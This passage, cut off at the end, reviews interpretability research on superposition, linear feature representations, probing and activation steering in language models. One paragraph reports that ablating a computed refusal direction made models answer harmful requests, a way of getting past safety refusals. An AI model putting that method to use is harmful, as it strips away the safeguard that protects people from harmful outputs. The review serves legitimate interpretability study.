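To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the compressed layer, which had none in the earlier models, and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. Many neurons each represented a single feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, meaning they represented several features, and some networks contained both kinds. This fits the usual explanation of polysemanticity, which *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes as a trade-off between features when neurons are limited.

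*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) shows that neurons can become polysemantic by chance even when there are enough for every feature. Training starts from random weights, so each feature is slightly better aligned with some neurons than with others. If training includes a penalty that favours sparse weights, each feature's strongest connection grows and its others shrink to zero. Two unrelated features, such as dogs and airplanes, may happen to have their strongest connection to the same neuron. If the two weights have opposite signs, the interference between the features is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so both can stay on that neuron.

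With $m$ features and $N$ neurons, there are about $m^2/2$ pairs of features. The chance that a pair shares its strongest neuron is $1/N$, and the signs are opposite in half of those cases, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about $m^2/(4N)$. For 256 features, the expected number is 64 with 256 neurons and still 4 with 4,096 neurons. In experiments over this range, the counts followed the formula fairly closely.

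The training inputs contained only one feature at a time, so sharing a neuron never caused an error. If the features had often occurred together, training might have separated them, so the result is mainly evidence about features that rarely do. It also shows that adding neurons would reduce this kind of polysemanticity only slowly. Lecomte and colleagues identify neural noise as another possible cause of it.

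### What carries over to language models?

Some conditions of the toy model plausibly hold in a transformer. Most features of text are rare, and the neurons that read the residual stream apply a nonlinear function. But the toy network has to reproduce every feature, while a language model needs only those that help it predict text. Also, researchers chose the toy model's features, but they have no list of a language model's features to check against.

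Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for an effect of superposition they could measure without such a list. They proposed that superposition partly explains why language models' prediction loss falls roughly as a power of their size, a regularity called a scaling law.

They began with a version of the toy model in which some features are more frequent than others. They controlled the amount of superposition with either weight decay or its opposite, a term that pushes each direction towards length 1. With weight decay, the network represented only the most frequent features, and most of the loss came from the features it dropped. The loss then followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. For example, if the $i$th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{1.2}$, the loss should fall in proportion to $1/d^{0.2}$, so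 doubling the number of dimensions $d$ reduces it by only 13%.

With the opposite term, the network represented all the features, and interference between them caused the loss. Because typical overlaps are about $1/\sqrt d$, the squared error should fall in proportion to $1/d$, which is an exponent of 1. In networks with 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions, Liu and colleagues measured exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different frequency patterns. When a few features were much more frequent than the rest, the loss fell even faster.

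Weight decay seems to have the opposite effect in Prieto and colleagues' study, where it encourages a form of superposition. Much of the difference comes from the data. Liu and colleagues used independent features, so a network with small weights has to drop some of them, whereas correlated words can share directions. The two studies also use different measures. Liu and colleagues count a feature as represented if its direction is longer than 1/2, which means a squared length above 1/4. In the solution with 10,000 words and 200 patterns, the average squared length is 0.02, so most words would count as missing even if a linear decoder could recover them from context.

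For language models, Liu and colleagues treated each vocabulary token as one feature and its unembedding vector as the feature's direction. They examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every vector had nonzero length, and the average squared cosine between them was roughly $1/d$, though with considerable scatter. They concluded that the models are in strong superposition.

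This conclusion is sound for the vocabulary, but it shows little about features such as "French" or "city". A model with 50,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions has more unembedding vectors than dimensions, whatever it learns. The overlaps are also about what random vectors would give, since their average squared cosine is $1/d$. The averaging argument behind the Welch bound shows that no set of many more than $d$ vectors can have an average far below this. So the measurement shows that token vectors are not crowded into a few directions, but it doesn't show that training arranged them to reduce interference. It also doesn't show how many features a token representation in the middle of the model contains, or how many are active at once. Researchers have to investigate those questions with learned dictionaries and other methods.

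The scaling result is more indirect. Liu and colleagues fitted the models' losses on four datasets with a term proportional to $1/d^{\alpha}$ plus a separate constant for each combination of model family and dataset. The best-fitting $\alpha$ was $0.91 \pm 0.04$. They inferred a value of $0.88 \pm 0.06$ from published results for the Chinchilla family of models. Both are close to the predicted value of 1.

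But wider models in these families are usually also deeper, so width alone may not be responsible. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss comes from processing in the layers, and that an exponent near 1 fits their account only if this part shrinks at a similar rate. They also cite another theory, which predicts a loss proportional to $1/d$ because a wider network averages out more noise. The exponent is therefore compatible with superposition but does not show that superposition is the cause. A stronger test would change the amount of superposition in a language model while keeping its width and depth fixed, as Liu and colleagues did in the toy model.

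## Why would training on text produce linear features?

Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token, which doesn't explicitly require it to represent features as directions. Researchers have tried to explain linear features by a transformer's operations, the way training fits probabilities, and regularities in the text.

### Layers that read by matrix multiplication

Elhage and colleagues called linear representations the natural format for neural networks, because linear functions make up most of a network's arithmetic. If a feature has its own direction, a later block can read it with one inner product. Other formats cost more. Suppose a layer uses a single direction for three features and marks them by the values 0, 1 and 2. A ReLU neuron that reads this value $h$ can't respond to 1 alone, because its output never both rises and falls as $h$ increases. Three neurons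 can do it together:

$$\text{ReLU}(h) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(h-1) + \text{ReLU}(h-2).$$

This is 1 at $h = 1$ and 0 at the other two values, but the network needs another matrix multiplication to add the three outputs.

The argument shows that linear features take little computation to use, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Elhage and colleagues presented the inefficiency of nonlinear formats as an intuition, and Lee and colleagues consider a related idea, that networks prefer to retrieve information with little computation, largely speculative. A feed-forward block has thousands of neurons and could use some of them to decode nonlinear features. The argument also doesn't explain why some features would be linear and others not.

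### A model of text with hidden concepts

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause in the training objective. They replaced real text with a simple process:

1. There are $m$ concepts, such as royalty and gender, each with the value 0 or 1. They may depend on each other.
2. Every combination of values has its own token, so "king" and "queen" can differ in gender and nothing else.
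3. A context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender.
4. The fixed concepts determine the probabilities of the open ones, and therefore of the next token.

The model that learns from this process consists of one adjustable vector $f$ for each kind of context and one adjustable vector $g$ for each token. A softmax turns their inner products into probabilities. The model has no layers, so if concepts become linear in it, transformer layers can't be the reason.

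Jiang and colleagues first prove a result about log-odds. Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the model makes the female token 1.5 times as likely as its male counterpart. Then $g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king})$ and $g(\text{woman}) - g(\text{man})$ both have an inner product of $\log 1.5$ with each of these context vectors. The two differences can therefore vary from each other only in directions orthogonal to all of these context vectors.

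The condition holds if the concepts are independent, but in real text they rarely are. For example, the odds of a female word are different after a sentence about nurses than after one about kings. Jiang and colleagues consider the condition restrictive, but their simulations produced linear concepts even when it did not hold.

Their second result explains this with gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly adjusts the vectors in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Some contexts fix gender, so every token of the other gender should have a probability of zero. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the inner products further apart. Let $v$ be the difference between a female token's vector and that of its male counterpart, and let $w_1$ and $w_0$ be the vectors of a context that fixes "female" and one that fixes "male". The relevant part of the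 loss is

$$e^{-w_1^\top v} + e^{w_0^\top v}.$$

Many vectors $v$ make this loss small, but gradient descent on losses of this form is known to converge to the direction that separates $w_1$ from $w_0$ by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the two contexts, so it is the same for every pair of tokens that differs in gender.

For example, let $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_0 = (0, -1)$, and keep both fixed. The loss is then $e^{-v_1} + e^{-v_2}$, and with very small training steps each coordinate follows $v_i(t) = \log\big(t + e^{v_i(0)}\big)$. Two pairs with arbitrary starting values develop as follows:

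| Training time $t$ | "queen" minus "king" | "woman" minus "man" | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, −1) | (0, 3) | −0.45 |
| 1 | (2.13, 0.31) | (0.69, 3.05) | 0.36 |
| 10 | (2.86, 2.34) | (2.40, 3.40) | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | (6.92, 6.91) | (6.91, 6.93) | 1.00 |

Jiang and colleagues also prove a version in which the context vectors change during training. In this version, all the vectors start out perpendicular to each other, the context vectors have equal lengths, and the token differences have equal lengths. Training then aligns the token differences with each other and with $w_1 - w_0$, so the vector that measures gender points the same way as the vector that changes it. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space roughly meet these starting conditions.

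The training objective alone gives no reason to measure angles between concepts with the ordinary inner product rather than another, such as the causal inner product, but gradient descent might. Learning the value of an unrelated concept leaves the odds of "queen" against "king" unchanged, so the resulting change in the context vector must be perpendicular to $g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king})$. If the vectors for measuring and changing a concept also coincide, unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions in the ordinary sense.

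### How well does the simple model match?

In simulations with three to seven concepts and as many dimensions as concepts, token differences for the same concept had average cosines between 0.97 and 1.00. Jiang and colleagues report that using fewer dimensions reduced the alignment only slightly. Leaving out some combinations of concepts reduced it more. With 12 concepts and an incomplete set of combinations and contexts, the average cosine was still 0.90 for tokens but fell to 0.55 for contexts.

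Real vocabularies are much less complete than that. If every combination of concepts needs its own token, LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens can cover at most 14 concepts. The gradient descent proof also covers only one part of the training objective, for one concept at a time.

Jiang and colleagues tested the predicted match between contexts and tokens in LLaMA-2 7B. They used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two near the end, such as "because it is too wide" and "because it is too narrow". The average cosine between the difference of the contexts and the difference of the corresponding tokens was 0.042, compared with 0.011 for mismatched pairs. They regard this as strong support for the theory, and note that natural language is complex and abstract concepts may need more than one dimension. The cosine was higher for matched pairs, as predicted, but a value of 0.042 means that the two vectors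 are almost perpendicular, whereas the theory predicts a value near 1. The result is therefore weak evidence that the same mechanism dominates in LLaMA-2.

### Does linear structure depend on the training run?

In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) prove that, under certain conditions, linear structure in the final layer is not an accident of one training run. Without such a proof, it might be, because two models could make the same predictions with very different internal vectors.

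Suppose two models with $d$ dimensions give every token the same probability in every context. For any tokens $a$ and $b$, the log of the ratio of their probabilities is also the same, so

$$\big(g_1(a) - g_1(b)\big)^\top f_1(x) = \big(g_2(a) - g_2(b)\big)^\top f_2(x).$$

Now choose $d$ pairs of tokens and make their difference vectors the columns of two matrices, $L_1$ and $L_2$. The $d$ equations combine into $L_1^\top f_1(x) = L_2^\top f_2(x)$. If both matrices are invertible,

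$$f_1(x) = (L_1^\top)^{-1}L_2^\top f_2(x),$$

which means that one fixed matrix converts every context vector of the second model into that of the first.

The diversity condition requires the matrices to be invertible. This takes at least $d + 1$ tokens, which models easily have, with tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions. Roeder and colleagues include GPT-2 and GPT-3 among the models with the form the theorem requires. An invertible matrix keeps parallel vectors parallel, and any linear probe on one model has an equivalent in the other. The matrix can change angles, so the theorem doesn't apply to claims that two concepts are perpendicular.

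*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and allows the two models to have different numbers of dimensions. Suppose the token differences of a model with three dimensions all lie in a plane. The part of a context vector perpendicular to that plane then has no effect on the predictions, so two models with the same predictions can differ completely in that part. *All or None* proves that the fixed matrix still exists for the part that does affect the predictions. It also proves that, under suitable conditions, several linear properties hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none of them.

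This means that a model's predictions determine the linear structure of its representations, at least in the final layer. It doesn't explain why that structure exists, because the predictions could also determine that there is none. The theorems also assume that two models make identical predictions, which separately trained language models never do. However, Roeder and colleagues found that models' representations came closer to being linear transformations of each other with more data, larger networks and longer training.

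Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, combined this approach with hidden concepts. Their concepts can have more than two values, and several combinations may produce the same text. They conclude that the final vector is approximately

$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c_1\mid x), \ldots, \log p(c_\ell\mid x)\big]^\top + b,$$

where $c_1, \ldots, c_\ell$ are all the combinations of concept values and $p(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability of combination $c_i$ given the context. If two contexts differ only in gender, only the probabilities for gender change, and $A$ turns that change into a direction. Adding the direction to a vector acts like changing the probability of "female", and a linear probe can undo $A$ to read that probability. Nothing in the formula makes the sum sparse, so even if it holds, it supports linear representation but not the sparse sums of the superposition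 hypothesis.

Besides the diversity condition, the approximation requires that the context and the next token together almost determine the concepts, and that the tokens compared in the proof each imply nearly the same probabilities for the concepts. A further condition limits how much the choice among these tokens can matter once the context is known. Liu and colleagues consider these assumptions mild. But $A$ is built from the differences between the tokens' concept probabilities, so making these differences small shrinks the linear term as well as the error. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the linear term remains larger than the error.

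Their test on language models is inconclusive. For 27 concepts from Park and colleagues' study, they computed difference vectors in the LLaMA-2 and Pythia models and trained a linear classifier for each concept. As predicted, each classifier aligned much more closely with its own concept's difference vector than with the others. But they trained the classifiers on the same word pairs they had used to compute the difference vectors, and unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. We would expect much the same pattern even if the theory were wrong.

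### Regularities in the text

The proofs assume certain patterns in the text. Earlier work on word vectors tried to explain linear analogies by these patterns. Arora and colleagues modelled text as generated by a hidden vector that drifts over the surface of a sphere and influences which words appear. Jiang and colleagues count this model among several accounts in which matching probability ratios lead to linear structure.

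The basic idea is easiest to see in a model that gives each word $w$ a vector $v_w$ and each neighbouring word $c$ a vector $u_c$, and fits their inner product to the log of how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. Then

$$(v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{queen}})^\top u_c = \log\frac{p(c\mid\text{king})}{p(c\mid\text{queen})}.$$

Suppose "he" is five times as common near "king" as near "queen", and also five times as common near "man" as near "woman". "Crown" may be common near "king" and "queen" and rare near "man" and "woman", but its ratio is about 1 within each pair. If the ratios match for every neighbouring word, and the vectors $u_c$ span the space, "king" minus "queen" must equal "man" minus "woman". A relation whose ratios vary from pair to pair has no common direction, which may be one reason analogy tests gave uneven results.

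Karkada and colleagues (2026) study how symmetries in co-occurrence can also affect the geometry. For example, if the number of times two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year, each row of the table of counts is the previous row shifted by one place. The main patterns of variation in such a table are waves. When neighbouring months occur together most often, the two strongest waves, apart from the constant one, are a sine and a cosine with a period of one year. A model that keeps these two gives month $j$ the coordinates $\big(\cos(30^\circ j), \sin(30^\circ j)\big)$, which place the twelve months on a circle. This matches the circle Prieto and colleagues found in Wikipedia word lists. Text statistics can therefore produce a plane for some features and a single direction for others.

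For transformers, the most direct evidence on text statistics concerns frequency. Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied facts that link a subject to an object, such as a country to its capital, in the open models GPT-J and OLMo 7B. As Lee and colleagues describe it, they tested whether one matrix $W$ and one offset $b$ per relation could turn the subject's vector in an intermediate layer into the object's vector in the final layer:

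$$h_{\text{object}} = W h_{\text{subject}} + b.$$

This tended to work for relations whose subjects and objects often appear together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals. It failed for rarer combinations, such as companies and their CEOs. Hernandez and colleagues (2024) had earlier found the same contrast between these two relations even though the model had learned both well, so missing knowledge is not an obvious explanation.

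The gradient-descent account would fit this result. In the example with "king" and "queen", the two differences had a cosine of only 0.36 early in training, and a rare pair might stay at that stage because training seldom adjusts it. But no one has shown that this is the cause. Merullo and colleagues also represent a relation as a whole matrix rather than a single direction, and countries and companies differ in more than frequency. Lee and colleagues note that the link between frequency and linearity may be only a correlation. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models on texts in which the same facts appear more or less often.

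### Why the middle layers?

All the proofs about language models concern the last-layer vector, which the model multiplies with the unembedding. Yet in the studies Lee and colleagues reviewed, probes and steering usually worked best in the middle layers. In one study of six features, including truthfulness and refusal, the best results came from layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Nonlinear representations appeared most often in the last layer, where the theory predicts linear ones.

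The proofs don't apply to the middle layers. Their central step cancels the softmax and leaves an inner product, but nonlinear blocks lie between a middle layer and the softmax. In principle, a model could transform its middle-layer vectors nonlinearly and undo the transformation in later layers without changing its predictions.

The architectural argument applies to middle layers, since the blocks after them all begin with linear maps. But the unembedding is also a linear map, so the argument gives no reason to expect linear structure to weaken at the end of the network.

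Lee and colleagues cite Skean and colleagues (2025), who used information theory, geometry and measures of stability to analyse why middle layers often provide better representations than the last one. That analysis concerns the quality of representations in general. It doesn't show why features in the middle layers should be linear, which Lee and colleagues list as an open problem.

A sentiment probe may become less accurate towards the end of the model partly because the last layer holds less information. Attention blocks read the vectors of earlier tokens, but no attention block comes after the last layer, so the final vector only has to predict one token. If a review's sentiment doesn't affect that token, the model can drop it by then. This would not explain why the last layer sometimes still holds a feature, such as the numbers in an addition problem, but arranges its values in a spiral.

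## What do probes and interventions show about linear features in language models?

The proofs about linear features cover only the last layer, so evidence about the other layers has to come from experiments. Most of these experiments train a probe, edit the representation, or do both.

### How the two methods work

To train a linear probe for "the text is in French", a researcher collects sentences labeled "French" or "not French", runs them through the model, and saves the token representation $h$ at one layer, often for the last token of the sentence. The researcher keeps the model's weights fixed and fits a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w^\top h + b$ is positive for French sentences and negative for the others, then measures the accuracy on new sentences. If the accuracy is high and well above that of always guessing the most common label, the feature is linearly accessible on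 that kind of text.

A steering experiment starts from a direction instead. A common choice is the difference of means, $\mu$, which is the average representation of the French sentences minus the average of the others. The researcher replaces $h$ with $h + \lambda\mu$ during a forward pass, lets the later layers process the result, and checks whether the model now writes French. This tests whether the direction can produce the behaviour. The researcher can also subtract the part of $h$ that lies along $\mu$ to test whether the behaviour depends on that direction.

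### Othello and the choice of feature

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a model that learned to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of earlier moves. It has eight layers, 512 dimensions and one token for each of the 60 squares on which a player can move. Nonlinear probes could recover whether each square was black, white or empty, but linear probes did poorly. This looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

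In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) repeated the test, this time labelling discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Method | Accuracy, lowest to highest layer score |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common colour for the square and turn | 61.8% |
| Linear probe, black/white/empty | 62.2% to 75.0% |
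| Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | 63.4% to 98.7% |
| Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% to 99.6% |

A short calculation explains the gap. For an occupied square, let $s$ be $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours", and let $t$ be $+1$ if black moves next and $-1$ if white does. The disc is black when $st = 1$ and white when $st = -1$. If the model represents $s$ and $t$ along two directions, a linear probe can compute only $\alpha s + \beta t + b$. This output averages $b$ over the two black cases, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and also over the two white cases, so no threshold can separate black from white. A nonlinear probe can separate them because it can multiply $s$ and $t$. A probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would be about 73% accurate over a 60-move game, close to the linear probes' 75%.

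Researchers could defend the hypothesis against almost any counterexample by relabelling a feature until it looks linear, so it matters that Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the new feature. In 1,000 positions, they added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the representation at every layer to flip one disc. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly fewer than with an earlier and more complicated nonlinear method. An edit is unlikely to pass this test by accident, because it has to produce a whole list of correct moves.

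The model's representation of the board does not fully explain how it chooses moves. From about the middle of the game, its predictions were often correct at an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model also uses simpler rules when few squares are empty. Othello is also much simpler than language, and researchers know from its rules which features to look for.

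### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for features that take a continuous range of values. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places worldwide through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the last token of each name. At a layer 60% of the way through the largest model, the probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.91 on places not used to train them. Linear probes reached 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City. Nonlinear probes with 256 neurons scored only slightly higher for places worldwide, at 0.93, and lower for New York, at 0.31.

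A probe can score highly even if the model has no map. Suppose the model had only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe could then multiply each country's feature by the latitude of the country's centre and add up the results. It would give both Marseille and Lille the latitude of the centre of France, but its $R^2$ for the whole world would still be high. The information about where countries are would come from the labels used to train the probe.

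To test this explanation, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when they trained the probes. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Chance would give an error of 0.5. In the largest model, leaving out a place's country raised this error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes usually placed the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents geography, since it could also have yes-or-no features for regions that cross borders.

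They also looked for signs that the model uses such features. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they found a neuron whose activity followed the release dates of songs, films and books. Setting this activity to different values changed the decade the model predicted for one work of each kind. So the neuron can affect predictions about dates, but the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the directions that the probes found.

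### True and false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how the LLaMA-2 models represent simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. They used the representation of the full stop at the end of each statement, because replacing it with the one from a similar statement strongly affected whether the model called the statement true. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words as true or false.

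Such a probe might detect probable text instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark checked this with negated statements, which are often true but improbable. For example, the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country after "Paris is not in". A probe trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some of these data sets, so the truth probes must use something besides probability.

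Not all the directions transferred. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements. At layer 12, the directions for city statements and their negations were roughly perpendicular. Marks and Tegmark suggest that these mismatches come from a second feature, such as "these two words are closely associated". Paris and France are associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so the feature correlates with truth in one data set and with falsehood in the other. Probes trained on statements together with their opposites generalized better, and larger models showed fewer of these conflicts.

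Marks and Tegmark then used the probes' directions to make the model treat false statements about Spanish words as true, and the reverse. An effect of 0 means that the edit did nothing. An effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements "true" as confidently as it did real truths. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Training data | Method | False to true | True to false |
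|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Probes trained with logistic regression, a standard classification method, were about as accurate as difference-of-means probes but much less effective for steering. The earlier example with "cat" and "happy" shows why this can happen. If happiness varies independently of cats, the difference of means between texts with and without cats is the representation vector of "cat", while a trained classifier's direction tilts towards the probe vector. But if the cat texts are also happier on average, the difference of means mixes the two features.

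In the last row of the table, the direction for probable text worked well for steering, although a probe based on it is a poor detector of truth in general. The steering may have worked because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 among the statements about Spanish words. The experiment shows that the model responds to these directions, but it doesn't fully establish that they represent truth.

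### From refusal to personas

Arditi and colleagues computed a refusal vector by subtracting a model's mean activation on harmless requests from its mean activation on harmful ones. Adding the vector made models refuse harmless requests, and removing its direction made them answer harmful ones. The two edits are stronger evidence together than either is alone, because they show both that the direction can cause refusal and that refusal normally depends on it. Other directions could also contribute to refusal.

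Later work covers more behaviours and newer models. Lee and colleagues list a 2025 study by Agarwal and colleagues that found directions for pessimism, persuasion, sycophancy and other behaviours in Qwen 2.5 7B and LLaMA-2 13B. They also list a study by Kim and colleagues that found a direction between liberal and conservative views in three 7-billion-parameter models.

But steering works much better for some concepts than for others. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) investigated when it works by testing six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 sets of multiple-choice questions, 26 about personas and the rest about truthfulness and safety. Each question had one answer that fitted the persona or behaviour and one that didn't. They computed the difference of means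 on half the questions and steered the model on the other half with different strengths $\lambda$. They measured steerability as the slope of the line relating $\lambda$ to the gap between the two answers' logits.

Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}.$$

The ratio's numerator is the squared distance between the two groups' average representations, and its denominator is the sum of the variation within each group. Across all models and data sets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for slightly more than half of the variation in steerability. Controlling for the data set or the layer lowered the correlation only to 0.74.

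Part of this correlation could come from the length of $\mu$, because a longer $\mu$ raises the ratio and, unless it is rescaled, also moves the representation further. But a second predictor, which measures only whether the differences between individual pairs point the same way as $\mu$, did almost as well, so length alone is unlikely to explain the result.

Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial representations in superposition, combining one known target direction with a sparse sum of others as noise. The ratio was high when $\mu$ aligned well with the target direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. It correlated much more weakly with the number of active features ($-0.33$) and hardly at all with the largest overlap between directions. This suggests that steering often fails because the data do not isolate the right direction, even if one exists. But the artificial data contained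 a linear feature by design, so this result can't show that every concept has one. Bhattarai and Alhanai also note that their evidence is correlational and that they didn't test whether steering makes freely written text less fluent.

### Facts that no linear map captures

The contrast between capitals and company CEOs comes from Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They studied 47 relations in GPT-J, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they asked whether a single matrix and offset could replace all of the model's computation from the subject's vector $s$ in a middle layer to the final vector, which the model uses to predict the answer.

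They didn't train a probe to find this linear map. They used the model's Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in the final vector changes when one slightly changes each number in $s$. If the model's computation is $F$, then near an example $s_0$

$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + W(s - s_0),$$

where $W$ is the Jacobian at $s_0$. Hernandez and colleagues averaged $W$ and the corresponding offset over eight examples, multiplied $W$ by a constant because the map underestimated changes, and applied the result to new subjects. Because they took $W$ from the model itself, the usual worry that a probe has learned the task on its own is less serious here.

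For 48% of the relations, the linear map gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. But for companies and their CEOs, none of the linear methods they tried matched it more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. The relations with the worst results mostly had names of people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly in one layer. (The frequency of the facts in the training text is another possible explanation.)

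The score considers only the first token of each answer. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that the score therefore can't distinguish "Bill Gates" from "Bill of Rights". This makes the test too lenient in some cases, but leniency can't explain the failure on CEOs. The failure refutes the idea that a model retrieves every fact it has learned by a linear map from the subject. The CEO's name could still have a linear representation elsewhere, for example at a later token.

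*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) examines how much information the model adds to the subject's vector before it processes the relation. In all seven models tested, this amount predicted which relations a linear map could capture. The link remained after controlling for the frequency of the answer tokens and for how many subjects share an answer.

### Information that the model does not use

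*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) shows that a probe can find information a model does not use. A one-layer version of Othello-GPT chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read the board from it. However, the model did not use that information to choose its moves, while a four-layer version did.

A language model's vectors can also encode an answer that the model doesn't output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a false statement, such as that the capital of England is Oslo. The model's top prediction was the true answer in only 2% of 11,891 prompts. Their linear map, applied to the vector for the last mention of the subject ("England" in this example), gave the true answer in 54%. An accurate probe for the true answer could therefore be a poor guide to what the model will write.

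Interventions are the obvious reply to this objection, but an edit can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues (2024) called this an interpretability illusion. Suppose a representation has two parts, $(u, w)$. The value of $u$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the feature, but no later layer uses it. The value of $w$ is always 0 on ordinary text, but changing it would affect later layers. The model gets the feature's value from somewhere else.

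A researcher now copies the component along $(1, 1)$ from a text with $u = 1$ into a text with $u = -1$. The edited vector is

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The output changes because $w$ is now 1. This makes the direction $(1, 1)$ appear to carry the feature, even though one of its components holds information the model doesn't use and the other, $w$, never changes on ordinary text.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, note that other researchers have disputed some of these criticisms. The problem is also more serious for some experiments than for others. An edit that flips a disc in Othello has to change a whole list of moves correctly, which an accidental pathway would rarely do. Tests with only two possible answers are easier to pass. Hernandez and colleagues found that for almost all relations, edits based on the linear map succeeded more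 often than the map correctly predicted the model's answers. An edit can therefore work even where the linear map describes the computation badly, which makes a successful edit weaker evidence for linearity than it seems.

### Why not allow nonlinear maps?

Sutter and colleagues show why it is risky to look for nonlinear features with nonlinear tools. They examined causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. For example, the sentence "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" should continue with "Anna". One possible algorithm first determines whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and then uses this to choose the name.

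To test it, a researcher runs the model on two sentences and transforms both representations with a reversible map. The researcher then replaces some of the first sentence's transformed numbers with those of the second, reverses the map, and lets the model finish. If those numbers encode the order of the names, the output should change as the algorithm predicts. Researchers train the map, which they usually require to be linear, to produce the predicted change, then measure how often it does so on new sentences.

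Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, under fairly weak assumptions, such a map exists for any algorithm and any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that every layer gives different inputs different vectors, and that for each possible output, every layer has some vector that leads to it. An unrestricted map can then rearrange the vectors so that every swap produces a vector that leads to the right output, which means a network can pass the test without implementing the algorithm.

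The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, but the experiments show that it is sometimes possible. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. These maps matched the algorithm on 100% of new sentences, even when the models had random weights. With linear maps, the match in the largest model improved roughly as the model learned to solve the task, and it was close to perfect only after full training.

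Linearity is thus partly a restriction that researchers impose to keep the test meaningful. It is also partly a finding, because the linear maps succeeded only after training and could have failed in the trained model too. Their success doesn't rule out nonlinear features in the model. In a small network trained to compare pairs of vectors, linear maps worked well in the early layers and much worse in the third, while nonlinear maps worked in all three. The third layer may encode the information nonlinearly, or the nonlinear map may have computed it, and this test can't distinguish between the two.

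## Do token representations lie in low-dimensional subspaces?

Probes and edits test one feature at a time, but the two hypotheses also imply that if only a few features are active on a token, its whole vector should lie near a subspace with only a few dimensions. Wang, Lu and colleagues turned a version of this idea into a mathematical model and designed a transformer around it. Other researchers have measured the dimension of representations in ordinary pretrained models and found values from about 10 to nearly 4,096, depending on what they counted.

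### Attention as denoising

The model divides $N$ tokens into $K$ groups, each with its own subspace of $p$ dimensions. The columns of the matrix $U_k$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace of group $k$. A token in that group has the representation

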